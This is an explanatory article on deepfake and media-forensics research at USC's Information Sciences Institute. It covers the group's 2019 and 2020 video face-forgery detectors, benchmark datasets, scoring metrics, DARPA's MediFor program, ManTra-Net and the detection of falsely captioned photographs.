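# Deepfake detection and media forensics research at the USC Information Sciences Institute

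## The research group and the problem of detecting altered faces

The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) is a computing research institute of the University of Southern California (USC). From 2013 to 2023 the computer engineer Wael AbdAlmageed worked there on media forensics, the study of whether a photograph, video or recording is what it appears to be. Much of his group's work concerned deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen. The group published two detectors for altered faces in video, one in 2019 and one in 2020, and several methods for catching altered or miscaptioned photographs. MediFor, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, provided much of the funding.

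### AbdAlmageed's group at ISI

Keith Uncapher founded the USC Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in 1972, after leaving the research organization RAND with several colleagues. DARPA, then called ARPA, paid for its early work on what became the internet. ISI had more than 400 staff, faculty and students at sites in California, Virginia and Massachusetts, according to its *2021 Annual Report* (2021). It belongs to USC's Viterbi School of Engineering but gets most of its funding from outside grants, and one of its associate directors calls it a "soft money" institute in its *2024 Year in Review* (2024). This reliance on grants probably explains why so much of the group's work matches the goals of particular government programs.

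AbdAlmageed studied at Mansoura University in Egypt and received his doctorate from the University of New Mexico in 2003. He was a research scientist at the University of Maryland from 2004 to 2013, according to a staff profile from the USC Information Sciences Institute (ISI). At USC, he was a research associate professor of electrical and computer engineering and a research director at ISI. He is now a full professor at Clemson University in South Carolina, according to his Clemson biography, *Wael Abd Almageed*.

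At ISI he founded the Visual Intelligence and Multimedia Analytics Laboratory (VIMAL). Its founding year is unclear. He called it "new" in an undated ISI seminar of the same name, and by 2021 it had three co-directors, Mohamed Hussein, Leonidas Spinoulas and Lida Dimitropoulou. The seminar notice lists two main lines of research, multimedia forensics and biometrics (recognizing people by face, fingerprint or iris). The two overlap because a biometric system must also tell a real face from an imitation, such as a mask or printed photograph that someone holds up to fool it.

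The 2019 paper on the face detector had six authors, all at ISI: Ekraam Sabir, Jiaxin Cheng, Ayush Jaiswal, AbdAlmageed, Iacopo Masi and Prem Natarajan. VIMAL's *Our People* page lists Sabir and Cheng as doctoral students. It lists Masi, a computer scientist, and Jaiswal, a research assistant, as former members.

It is not clear what became of VIMAL after AbdAlmageed left. The laboratory's website still names him as founding director, and the latest announcement on its news page dates from January 2022, roughly a year or more before he left. ISI's artificial intelligence division still listed deepfake detection among its research areas in 2024, after he had left.

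### The other USC detector of June 2019

Two USC teams presented deepfake detectors in the same week of June 2019, at a computer vision conference in Long Beach, California. Blumenthal (2019) covered both in *Deep Fakes*, a USC news story, but partly conflated them. She wrote that the ISI researchers built a model of an individual's face from verified videos of that person, then checked new videos against it. The ISI paper, *Recurrent Convolutional Strategies for Face Manipulation Detection in Videos* (Sabir, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), includes no such step. The ISI team trained a network on genuine and altered videos of many people so that it could assess faces that were not in its training data.

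The other team came up with the idea of modeling individuals. Its members were Shruti Agarwal and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yuming Gu, Mingming He, Koki Nagano and Hao Li of USC's Institute for Creative Technologies, which split off from ISI in 1999. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal et al., 2019) starts from the observation that people have habits of movement when they speak. For example, a politician may tend to raise their eyebrows while tilting their head, and an impersonator controlling a fake of that politician's face will usually not reproduce the habit.

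To measure such habits, they used software to track 20 quantities in each video, including eyebrow raising, lip tightening, head tilt and the width of the mouth. For every ten-second clip, they computed how strongly each pair rose and fell together. Twenty quantities make 190 pairs, so each clip became a list of 190 correlations. A classifier learned the range of those lists in genuine footage of one person and flagged clips that fell outside it. They built models for Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren.

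The approach relies on head and face movements, which are coarse enough to survive when someone shrinks or recompresses a video. But it needs a lot of footage. The team downloaded almost 19 hours of video of Obama and kept about 12.5. A later paper that builds on the technique, *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022), acknowledges that this is practical for only a few world leaders, and adds that a person's mannerisms may differ between a formal address and an unscripted interview. A private citizen whose face appears in a pornographic fake has no archive of speeches to compare it with. ISI's kind of detector could in principle help that person, but it relies on finer traces that are easier to destroy.

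### How four methods alter a face

A detector needs to train on many forgeries to work on people who aren't in its training data. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) supplied them. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and the University Federico II of Naples, chose 1,000 YouTube videos, screening them by hand for unobstructed, nearly frontal faces. They then ran four automatic forgery methods on the collection, producing 4,000 fake videos with more than 1.8 million altered images. An earlier version of the paper included only three of the methods, the same three that ISI tested in 2019.

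One method is called Deepfakes, capitalized to distinguish it from deepfakes in general. It swaps one person's face for another's using two neural networks called autoencoders. Each autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list.

Suppose a forger has a video of Anna and wants it to show Ben. The forger collects pictures of both and trains one shared encoder and a separate decoder for each person. Each picture passes through the encoder, and the decoder for the person shown rebuilds it. The software repeatedly compares the rebuilt pictures with the originals and adjusts the networks to shrink the difference. Because the encoder serves both decoders, its output comes to describe mainly what any face can have, such as a pose, an expression or a direction of light. Ben's distinctive features end up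 mostly in his decoder.

To make the swap, the forger passes each frame of Anna's video through the shared encoder as before, but sends the resulting numbers to Ben's decoder, which produces Ben's face with Anna's expression and pose. The forger then blends the new face into the frame to hide its edge. This takes time because the forger has to train the networks again for each pair of people. Agarwal and colleagues used about 5,000 images per politician to make face swaps of a similar design for testing their own detector.

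FaceSwap has the same aim but uses older computer graphics. It finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, fits a three-dimensional template to them, projects the source face onto the target and corrects the color. It can run on an ordinary processor.

The remaining two methods perform face reenactment, which transfers the expressions of one person (the source) to the face of another (the target) while keeping the target's identity. Face2Face builds a three-dimensional model of the target's face from the video and animates it frame by frame using 76 numbers that describe the source's expression. NeuralTextures trains a network to render the target's face from a learned surface texture, and in this dataset it changes only the area around the mouth.

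People found reenactment harder to spot. Rössler and colleagues showed 204 participants, mostly computer science students, 60 images each, for two to six seconds per image, and asked whether each image was real or fake. Participants mostly did worse than chance on NeuralTextures images, probably because the face still belongs to the right person and only the mouth has moved.

Other collections include Celeb-DF, which pairs real videos of celebrities with face-swapped ones, and the preview set of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest for which Facebook filmed paid actors. A detector that does well on the collection it was trained on may do much worse on another, so researchers also run cross-dataset tests, which use fakes from a collection not used in training.

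### Flicker, and the networks that look for it

The ISI group started from a weakness in these tools, which alter a video one frame at a time. Sabir and colleagues note that nothing in the tools forces one altered frame to agree with the next. For example, a tool might leave a slightly broken jawline in one frame. It then starts over on the next frame, where the head has turned a little, and the break moves or disappears. Either frame might look real on its own, but when the video plays, the jaw flickers in a way that a filmed jaw does not.

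This approach relied on a weakness in the tools of the time, and a forger who made successive frames consistent would remove the clue. A similar clue had already been lost. As Agarwal and colleagues recount, researchers had noticed that people in early face swaps blinked too rarely, because the training pictures seldom showed closed eyes. Soon after the researchers published this finding, newer forgery methods included blinking.

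Detecting flicker takes two kinds of network. The first, a convolutional network, processes a single image. It slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns, such as edges or patches of blur, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The output is a list of numbers, called features, that summarizes the frame. Such a network can learn to recognize a smeared eye or a bad seam, but it can't detect changes from one frame to the next.

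A recurrent network supplies that. It reads the features of one frame after another and carries a running summary forward, which it updates at each step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the features of frame $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is a summary of all earlier frames, and $f$ is an update rule that the network learns from examples. A jawline that shifts erratically between frames can affect $h_t$ in a detectable way even when each $x_t$ looks plausible. ISI's 2019 detector combines the two parts in a recurrent-convolutional network.

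### What compression does to the traces

Almost all video seen online has been compressed. Social networks commonly use a standard called H.264, which saves space by storing fine detail only approximately. This can erase many of the marks that forgery leaves, such as a faint seam, a patch of skin that is slightly too smooth, or an odd relation between neighboring pixels. Agarwal and colleagues call this laundering. An ordinary upload can do it even if the forger doesn't intend it, and so can resizing a video or adding a little noise.

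Rössler and colleagues prepared their videos at three levels of quality to measure how much compression impairs detection. The lightly compressed versions look almost identical to the originals, while the heavily compressed ones are visibly poor. The table shows the share of images that people and two of the automatic detectors judged correctly.

| | Uncompressed | Light compression | Heavy compression |
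|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 68.7% | 66.6% | 58.7% |
| Hand-designed pixel statistics | 97.6% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| XceptionNet | 99.3% | 95.7% | 81.0% |

The method in the second row counts how often certain patterns of four neighboring pixels occur. It is nearly perfect on raw video, but it loses most of its advantage over the human participants under compression that a viewer would hardly notice, and does worse than they do under heavier compression. XceptionNet, a large convolutional network first trained to classify ordinary photographs, loses far less accuracy, but its error rate still rises from less than one in a hundred images to about one in five. A detector's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the compression level.

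### How to score a detector

A detector usually gives each video a score, with higher scores for more suspicious videos, and the user picks a threshold above which to call a video fake. The detection rate is the share of fakes the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine videos it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, combines the two into one figure, which can mislead badly when most of the test items are fake. FaceForensics++ sets aside 140 of its original videos for testing. Each has one fake made by each of four methods, so the test set contains 140 genuine videos and 560 fakes. A program that calls every video fake gets 560 of 700 right and scores 80%, despite a false alarm rate of 100%. A detector that catches 420 of the fakes, or three quarters, and wrongly flags only 7 of the genuine videos gets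 420 + 133 = 553 right and scores 79%, slightly lower than the first program even though it is far more useful.

Rössler and colleagues also set up a public benchmark of 1,000 images, taken from videos they had resized and recompressed in undisclosed ways, and kept the labels secret. XceptionNet recognized 96% of the Deepfakes images and 81% of the NeuralTextures images, but only 52.4% of the genuine ones. It called nearly half of the genuine images fake partly because the researchers had set it to answer "fake" whenever the software failed to find the face. Its overall accuracy was 70.1%. The published percentages fit a test of 500 genuine and 500 fake images, in which case XceptionNet caught 439 fakes and raised 238 false alarms.

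Researchers therefore often report the AUC, short for area under the curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes, and the area beneath it equals the chance that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 50%, as does calling everything fake, and perfect ranking gives 100%. The AUC does not depend on the share of test items that are fake.

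AUC also has a weakness, because it averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would use. On a large platform nearly all uploads are genuine, and a false alarm rate of 5% would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million genuine videos. Two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly at the strict thresholds such a platform would need. Sabir and colleagues therefore also plotted their curves on a logarithmic scale, which expands the region where false alarms are rare.

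## Two detectors that read a face across video frames

### How the 2019 detector works

Sabir and colleagues wanted to catch the flicker that frame-by-frame forgery leaves. A genuine face also changes from frame to frame, because people nod, tilt their heads and lean toward the camera. A network would have to learn to ignore this movement before it could detect a jaw that jumps between frames. The group therefore removed most of the movement beforehand with face alignment, which puts the eyes, nose and mouth in the same place in every frame.

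They cropped the face out of each frame using masks supplied with FaceForensics++. (A video from the web comes without such masks, so a user would need face-finding software for this step.) Another program then located seven points: the four corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. To line these points up with a fixed template, the alignment moves each point $p$ of the picture to

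$$p' = s\,R(\theta)\,p + t$$

Here $s$ enlarges or shrinks the face, $R(\theta)$ rotates it within the plane of the picture, and $t$ shifts it horizontally and vertically. The transformation has four adjustable numbers per frame, which is enough to cancel a tilted head or a step toward the camera. It cannot bend the face, so if a forgery tool has distorted the jawline, the distortion remains.

The aligned crops go into DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The group chose it because marks such as a discontinuous jawline or a blurred eye are simple local patterns, which DenseNet keeps available to its later layers. ResNet50, another common network, did worse in most settings.

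DenseNet turns each of five frames into a list of features. One recurrent network processes the five lists in order, and another processes them in reverse. The forward network updates its summary four times after the first frame, so information from that frame may fade, but the reverse network processes that frame last. The detector classifies the frames using the final output of both networks.

The group first trained DenseNet to tell real frames from fake ones, one frame at a time, then added the recurrent part and trained everything together. This meant that errors in the final classification could also change which features DenseNet extracted. David Güera and Edward Delp had built a recurrent deepfake detector in 2018, but they used a convolutional network trained beforehand, and their detector read the frames in only one direction.

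### What the extra frames contributed

The group tested only on the heavily compressed version of FaceForensics++ because existing detectors already scored above 98% on the higher-quality versions. The table shows accuracy in percent for the three forgery methods then in the dataset. The XceptionNet row shows results for the earlier baseline from Rössler and colleagues.

| | Deepfakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap |
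|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, one frame | 93.46 | 89.8 | 92.72 |
| DenseNet, one frame | 94.5 | 90.65 | 91.04 |
| DenseNet, five frames | 94.7 | 89.8 | 93.11 |
| DenseNet, one aligned frame | 96.4 | 87.18 | 96.1 |
| DenseNet, five aligned frames, read forward | 96.7 | 93.21 | 95.8 |
| DenseNet, five aligned frames, read both ways | 96.9 | 94.35 | 96.3 |

The finished detector beat the baseline on all three methods, by 3.4 to 4.6 points. But on the two face-swapping methods, Deepfakes and FaceSwap, it achieved nearly all of the improvement with a single aligned frame. Adding four more frames and a recurrent layer gained 0.5 points on Deepfakes and 0.2 on FaceSwap. The paper gives one figure per setting with no margin of error, so differences this small could easily be noise.

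On Face2Face, by contrast, using a sequence of aligned frames raised accuracy from 87.18% to 94.35%. About half of that gain made up for a loss from alignment, since a single unaligned frame scored 90.65%. The remaining 3.7 points are still the paper's clearest evidence that temporal information helps detection. A likely reason is that reenactment leaves fewer traces in any one frame than a face swap does. Five unaligned frames did slightly worse than one, so the sequence helped here only after alignment had removed the head movement.

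A later paper, *Exploring Temporal Coherence for More General Video Face Forgery Detection* (2021), suggests why the sequence added so little elsewhere. According to the paper, forged videos contain marks within a frame, such as blur and blending edges, as well as inconsistencies between frames. The marks within a frame are normally stronger, and a video network with no special design learns those rather than the inconsistencies. If ISI's network did the same with the face swaps, it would have behaved much like a single-frame detector, even though it received five frames.

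Two more elaborate versions were less accurate. In one, the group replaced the seven-point alignment with a small network that learned how to shift and stretch each face. Accuracy fell to 91.7% on Deepfakes, 87.46% on Face2Face and 93.2% on FaceSwap. The group found training unstable and suspected that the rest of the network could not adapt while the alignment kept changing. The other version attached a recurrent network to each of DenseNet's four blocks to follow fine and coarse patterns separately. It scored 94.4%, 89.9% and 94.8%, perhaps because it overfitted, with too many parameters for a dataset of 1,000 original videos.

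Haliassos, Vougioukas and colleagues (2020), a group outside ISI, later retrained a detector of this design for *Lips Don't Lie*. They combined a DenseNet with a recurrent layer, gave it five-frame clips and trained it on all four forgery methods in the final FaceForensics++. Under heavy compression it classified 90.1% of videos correctly, against 89.0% for a single-frame XceptionNet that they also retrained. Under light compression both scored 97.0%. The differences in ISI's own table are also small.

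### What "96 percent" covers

In USC's press release of June 20, 2019, Blumenthal wrote that the detector identified deepfakes with 96 percent accuracy. Four days later, Fox News used the number in a headline, *New tool detects deepfakes with 96 percent accuracy, researchers say* (2019). It is a fair rounding of the paper's results, since the three final scores average 95.85%. But those scores cover only three forgery methods, all present in the training data and each tested separately on a single dataset.

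Scoring one method at a time makes the task easier. XceptionNet's baseline scores ranged from 89.8% to 93.46% on the separate methods, but when Rössler and colleagues trained a single XceptionNet on all three, its accuracy under heavy compression was 85.49%. Whether a detector has been trained on a method matters even more. Haliassos and colleagues trained their copy of the ISI design on three methods other than FaceSwap, then tested it on FaceSwap under light compression. Its AUC was 47.6%, slightly worse than guessing, and XceptionNet's was 51.2%.

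AbdAlmageed stated part of this limit in *Examining a video's changes over time helps flag deepfakes*, an article in The Conversation, where he wrote that his team had so far found that level of accuracy only on FaceForensics++. He also wrote that they detected deepfakes 96% of the time, which describes a detection rate, whereas the paper reports accuracy.

Other claims in the press release match the paper less closely. Blumenthal wrote that the group had tested the tool on over 1,000 videos, but 720 of the dataset's 1,000 originals were for training and 140 for tuning. That left 140 originals and their altered versions for the test. She also wrote that the tool needs less computing than frame-by-frame methods. The paper contains no timings, and adding a recurrent layer to a per-frame network increases the computation.

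According to the press release, the researchers built a model for each individual, but AbdAlmageed told a reporter by email that the model was "general for any person", as quoted in Vice's *AI Can Now Detect Deepfakes by Looking for Weird Facial Movements*. A later magazine version of the press release, USC Viterbi's *Researchers Develop Forensic Techniques to Identify ‘Deepfakes’*, refers to "a model for human faces" instead. Alignment may have caused some of the confusion. In the press release, the researchers lay many videos of a person on top of one another, while AbdAlmageed describes stacking the face pictures from one video, as in a flip-book.

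### The two branches of the 2020 detector

An accuracy of 96% also doesn't show how many genuine videos a detector would wrongly flag if it were set to catch most fakes. AbdAlmageed and Iacopo Masi, who had both worked on the 2019 detector, studied this with three other ISI researchers in *Two-branch Recurrent Network for Isolating Deepfakes in Videos* (Masi, Killekar and colleagues, 2020). They first rebuilt the 2019 DenseNet without its recurrent layer and tested it on heavily compressed Deepfakes. It caught 81.5% of the fakes when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine items.

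Their new detector reads ten aligned faces instead of five and takes one frame in every seven, so a sequence spans about two seconds of ordinary video. Each face goes through two parallel branches. The first is a regular DenseNet block that works on the picture's colors, and the second adds a filter to the same kind of block to remove most of what makes the picture recognizable as a face.

The filter works much like subtracting a blurred copy of a photograph from the photograph. The blurred copy contains the broad shapes and shading, so what remains is edges and fine texture, which engineers call the higher frequencies. If $x$ is the set of features entering the filter, its output is

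$$x' = w\big(x - \mathrm{up}(\mathrm{down}(G\,x))\big)$$

where $G$ blurs, "down" shrinks the result and "up" enlarges it again. The network does this at three scales, and $w$ is a learned filter that merges the three results.

Masi and colleagues expected to find forgery traces in what remains for two reasons. Most deepfake tools learn by reducing the average difference between pixels, which tends to produce slightly blurry faces. Their decoders also enlarge a small picture into a large one, which leaves other marks. In the color branch, the much stronger pattern of the face can mask these faint traces. The network then merges the branches, passes the result through three more DenseNet blocks and processes the sequence in both directions with a recurrent layer.

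### A loss with one center and two radii

A loss is the number that training minimizes. The 2019 detector used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which rewards the network for putting genuine and fake faces on the correct sides of a boundary. Masi and colleagues found that under this loss the scores of genuine faces spread toward those of the fakes, which leads to false alarms, so they wanted the genuine faces packed tightly together.

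Their network turns each face sequence into a list of 256 numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Before training, they ran all the genuine training sequences through the network and averaged the resulting points. That average is the center $c$, and it stays fixed from then on. For a training batch with $N$ genuine sequences $I_i$ and $M$ fake sequences $J_j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \|\Phi(I_i)-c\|-r^-\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max\big(0,\ r^+-\|\Phi(J_j)-c\|\big)$$

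where $\Phi$ is the network and $\|\cdot\|$ is distance. The inner radius $r^-$ was 0.042 and the outer radius $r^+$ was 1.638.

The first sum pulls genuine faces toward the center. A genuine sequence at distance 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.458, and one closer than 0.042 adds nothing. Without that small allowance, training would push every genuine face toward a single point, which encourages overfitting. The second sum pushes fakes away from the center. A fake at distance 1.0 adds 0.638, and one beyond 1.638 adds nothing, so the network cannot keep lowering its loss by moving fakes farther away instead of bringing genuine faces closer. Dividing each sum by its number of sequences keeps the larger class from dominating. After training, the distance from the center is the suspicion score.

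The group adapted this from one-class classification, in which a program learns what normal examples look like and treats anything else as suspect. This suits deepfake detection because forgery methods keep changing while genuine faces do not. However, the ISI version still learns from known fakes, so it only partly avoids the problem of changing forgery methods.

The detection rate on heavily compressed Deepfakes at 1% false alarms rose from 81.5% to 92.84% when Masi and colleagues together introduced the new loss, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), and slower learning in some layers than in others. They attribute most of the gain to the loss, but the published figures do not separate the effects of the three changes.

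The effect of the second branch and the recurrent layer is harder to judge. At the same false alarm rate, the complete model caught 92.54% of fakes, no more than the version with neither. It did better at even lower false alarm rates. Averaged over all rates up to 1%, it detected 81.53%, compared with 76.04% for the simpler version.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar fakes

The new detector reached a video-level AUC of 99.12% at medium compression on FaceForensics++, which by then included four forgery methods, compared with 92.50% for XceptionNet. At high compression, the new detector reached 91.10% and XceptionNet 86.75%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 14 of the 140 genuine test videos, the new detector caught 550 of the 560 fakes at medium compression but only 408 at high compression, where XceptionNet caught 385.

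The comparison depends heavily on how well XceptionNet is trained. When Haliassos and colleagues trained it themselves, it reached 99.3% at medium compression and 92.0% at high compression, slightly above the two-branch detector at both levels. So the lead that Masi and colleagues reported on this dataset probably comes more from a weak baseline than from their design.

Their cross-dataset test is more informative. They trained on heavily compressed FaceForensics++ videos and tested on Celeb-DF without retraining. In *Celeb-DF*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) set out to remove the visible faults of earlier collections. They generated faces at 256 by 256 pixels, where earlier tools typically used 64 or 128, matched skin colors better and hid the edges of the swapped region. They also smoothed the positions of the facial landmarks over time to reduce flicker, the clue the 2019 detector was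 built to find.

Here the two-branch detector reached an AUC of 76.65%. The best XceptionNet in the comparison reached 73.04%, and Haliassos and colleagues later got 73.7% from their own XceptionNet and 69.8% from their copy of the 2019 design. The two-branch detector therefore transferred better than both XceptionNet and the 2019 design, by about 3 to 7 points.

It still missed most of the fakes, catching 39.70% of them at a 10% false alarm rate. The official test set has 178 genuine videos and 340 fakes, according to *Deepfake Detection* (2022), a survey of detectors. The detector therefore caught 135 fakes, missed 205 and wrongly flagged about 18 genuine videos. The XceptionNet with the 73.04% AUC caught only 64 fakes at the same false alarm rate. Another XceptionNet, trained on more heavily compressed video, had a lower AUC of 69.70% but caught 118.

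Celeb-DF is also a limited test, because all its fakes come from one face-swapping method. Its makers acknowledge in *Celeb-DF++* (2025), which describes an enlarged version, that one method is too few to judge how well a detector generalizes. Detectors now score much higher on Celeb-DF. One trained on FaceForensics++ reached a video-level AUC of 95.1% in *Revisiting Cross-Reconstruction for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026).

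Masi and colleagues then tried the preview set of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, again without retraining the network. Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019), in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, had degraded many of its test clips by lowering the frame rate, resolution or encoding quality. They scored detectors by weighted precision:

$$wP = \frac{TP}{TP + 100\,FP}$$

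$TP$ is the number of fakes caught and $FP$ is the number of genuine videos flagged. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are fake. Multiplying $FP$ by 100 roughly estimates precision on a platform where fakes are much rarer than in the test set. The table converts the published logarithms into percentages.

| Weighted precision when aiming to catch | 10% of fakes | 50% of fakes | 90% of fakes |
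|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet on face crops | 13.5% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Two-branch, thresholds chosen on the test clips | 7.7% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Two-branch, thresholds chosen beforehand | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

The bottom row is the fair comparison, since Dolhansky and colleagues also chose XceptionNet's thresholds beforehand, on the training clips. The two-branch detector does better only in the last column, where about one in 41 flagged videos would be fake, compared with one in 59 for XceptionNet. The two-branch detector's thresholds also carried over poorly to the test clips. The threshold meant to catch 10% of fakes caught 9.0% in validation, with a weighted precision of 9.9%, but caught only 4.2% in the test clips.

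Masi and colleagues concluded that for use across the web there was "significant room for improvement at low false alarm rates". They planned to vary the training data more and to add genuine faces from outside the forgery datasets. Their examples of errors on Celeb-DF also suggest a need for more varied training data. They attributed a false alarm to poor lighting and a missed fake to heavy facial hair, which the training videos may have lacked.

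## Altered photographs, false captions and the two DARPA programs

### MediFor and its three tests of integrity

The two video detectors belonged to a larger effort to check photographs and videos of every kind. DARPA began its Media Forensics program, MediFor, in 2016, when capable editing software had become so common that forgers had the advantage. DARPA's program page describes the goal as a single platform that would automatically detect manipulations, explain how they were made, and assess the overall integrity of an image or video. Forensic tools at the time each did only part of this.

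Matt Turek, the program's manager, distinguished three levels of integrity in a talk covered in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI*. Digital integrity concerns whether the pixels are consistent with one another. Physical integrity concerns whether the scene obeys the laws of physics. For example, a boat moving through water should leave a realistic wake. Semantic integrity concerns whether outside information contradicts a claim about the picture. MediFor researchers trained a network to estimate temperature and humidity from a photograph's pixels, so that an analyst could compare the estimates with weather records for the place and date in the caption.

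The program also combined its many detectors' results into one summary score so that analysts could look first at the items with the lowest integrity, as Turek explained in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*.

ISI's MediFor project was called DiSPARITY. The institute lists all three levels among the project's aims, along with "subject-agnostic" deepfake detection, which uses detectors that, like those of 2019 and 2020, are not built around one person. GRIP-UNINA, a research group at the Naples university that helped create FaceForensics++, also lists DiSPARITY among its projects.

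### How NIST tested the tools

DARPA had the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluate the teams' systems. NIST defined the tasks, built the test sets and wrote the scoring software, according to *2018 MediFor Challenge* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2019). Besides deciding whether a file had been altered, a system might have to mark the altered region, decide whether a photograph came from a particular camera or event, or search a large collection for the pictures used to make a composite image.

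Progress varied a lot between tasks. In *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020) reported results for 25 teams. The best system for checking whether a photograph showed a claimed event reached an AUC of 85%, while the best for detecting altered video reached 59%, only nine points above guessing.

Building a fair test was difficult because nobody can reliably reconstruct the edits from a finished picture. The people who made the test images therefore used software that recorded each step as they worked. They could not cover every combination of edits. Fiscus, Guan and colleagues calculated in *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (2020) that 70 editing operations applied in chains of four, with two settings and 125 examples of each chain, would require about six billion images.

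The final evaluation, in spring 2020, used 20,000 images. The company Mayachitra had the highest AUC for detecting altered images, 81.4%. A system from Purdue University and the Politecnico di Milano had an AUC of 81% but caught only 43.6% of the altered images at a 5% false alarm rate. ISI entered systems under three team labels and did not have the top score.

ISI did come first at marking the altered region, among 21 systems that teams had handed over for others to run. NIST scored this task with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

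$$MCC = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of altered pixels the system marked, $FP$ the number of genuine pixels it marked, $FN$ the number of altered pixels it missed, and $TN$ the number of genuine pixels it left alone. A perfect map scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. ISI's system scored 0.247. For comparison, if 100 pixels in a 1,000-pixel picture were altered, a system that marked 100 pixels and got 32 of them right would score 0.244. NIST also computed the score at whichever threshold worked best for each image, which a user cannot do without already knowing which pixels were altered.

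NIST later opened its tests to everyone as the Open Media Forensics Challenge, which reused MediFor's images and videos and has also ended. In *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2020-2021*, Guan, Lee and colleagues (2021) counted more than 500 people and 200 organizations that had received the data since 2016.

### ManTra-Net and the traces of editing

Splicing pastes part of one photograph into another. Copy-move duplicates something within the same photograph, and removal covers something up. A forger may combine these and then blur or sharpen the result, so a detector built for one operation can easily miss the others. *ManTra-Net* (Wu, AbdAlmageed and Natarajan, 2019) presents a single network designed to handle known kinds of forgery, combinations of them, and kinds absent from its training data. The network accepts a photograph of any size and produces a map of how likely each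 pixel is to be forged.

The first of its two parts is a convolutional network that learns how editing changes pixels by training to recognize 385 fine-grained types of manipulation. The training doesn't require a collection of real forgeries, because researchers can edit ordinary pictures themselves and so already know which manipulation each one contains. *On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) explains that researchers then discard the layer that names the manipulation and keep the features beneath it. These features describe traces of processing, regardless of what the picture shows.

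The second part looks for places where the traces differ from their surroundings. It expresses each feature as a Z-score,

$$z = \frac{f-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $f$ is the feature's value at one point, $\mu$ is its average over a larger area and $\sigma$ is its typical spread there. Suppose a feature that responds to noise averages 10 across a photograph, with a spread of 2. A pasted face with a value of 16 gets a Z-score of 3 and stands out, even if its edges are invisible. A recurrent network then weighs these differences and produces the map. The video detectors used such a network to read successive frames, but here it reads comparisons made over areas of different sizes.

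ManTra-Net can in principle detect an unfamiliar edit because its second part only has to find a region with a different history from the rest, without identifying the edit. Relying on this comparison also limits it. If someone blurs or brightens the whole photograph evenly, no region is unusual. If a forger replaces most of the picture, the genuine remainder may look like the anomaly. Recompression by a social network is also a problem because it puts the same new traces over the genuine and forged parts.

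### A genuine photograph with a false caption

An unaltered photograph can mislead people just as well as an altered one, but ManTra-Net detects only alterations. *Deep Multimodal Image-Repurposing Detection* (Sabir, AbdAlmageed and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a protest in Chile that someone presented as a protest in North Dakota. ISI researchers call this image repurposing, and they treat the photograph, its caption and its location as a "package" whose parts should be consistent.

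In its first attempt, in 2017, the group created false packages by giving photographs captions chosen at random from other photographs. A picture of an elephant could get a caption about a dining table, a mismatch that is obvious without a detector. For the 2018 paper, Sabir and colleagues built a harder dataset called MEIR from photographs on Flickr. To make the false captions, they changed only the name of a person, place or organization.

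One genuine package shows a former convent in Mexico, with the caption "Ex Convento at Cuilapan De Guerrero completed in 1555". The altered caption reads "Ex Convento at Dorena Bridge completed in 1555", and the attached coordinates point to Oregon, where that bridge stands. Because the caption and coordinates were changed together, they still agree, and detecting that they are wrong requires outside information.

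MEIR includes a reference collection of 82,156 genuine packages. The researchers grouped photographs taken within about 1.3 kilometers of each other, then kept together those with similar pictures and text. They placed about half of each group in the reference collection. They used the other 57,940 packages, half of them altered, for training and testing.

The 2018 system first searches the reference collection for the package most like the one in question. It picks

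$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\sum_m s(f_{qm}, f_{rm})$$

where $f_{qm}$ and $f_{rm}$ describe the picture, text or location ($m$) of the questioned package $q$ and a reference package $r$, and $s$ measures their similarity. For the convent, the false coordinates pull the search toward Oregon, while the picture and the words "Ex Convento" and "1555" pull it toward Mexico. Using all three kinds of information, the search found a related package for 93.6% of the genuine packages but only 66.1% of the altered ones.

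A failed search could do harm, since a genuine caption will also differ from the caption of some unrelated photograph. One part of the network therefore estimates whether the two packages are related, and another compares them for signs of manipulation. The first controls how much of the second's output gets through:

$$y_{out} = y_{in} * \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$$

Here $y_{in}$ is the result of the comparison, $x$ is the evidence that the packages are related, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. The function $\sigma$ gives numbers between 0 and 1, which multiply the comparison entry by entry. If the retrieved photograph shows an unrelated bridge in Oregon, the network can push these numbers toward 0 so that the comparison has little effect. A separate part checks whether the questioned package is coherent by itself, and a final layer combines the results into a verdict.

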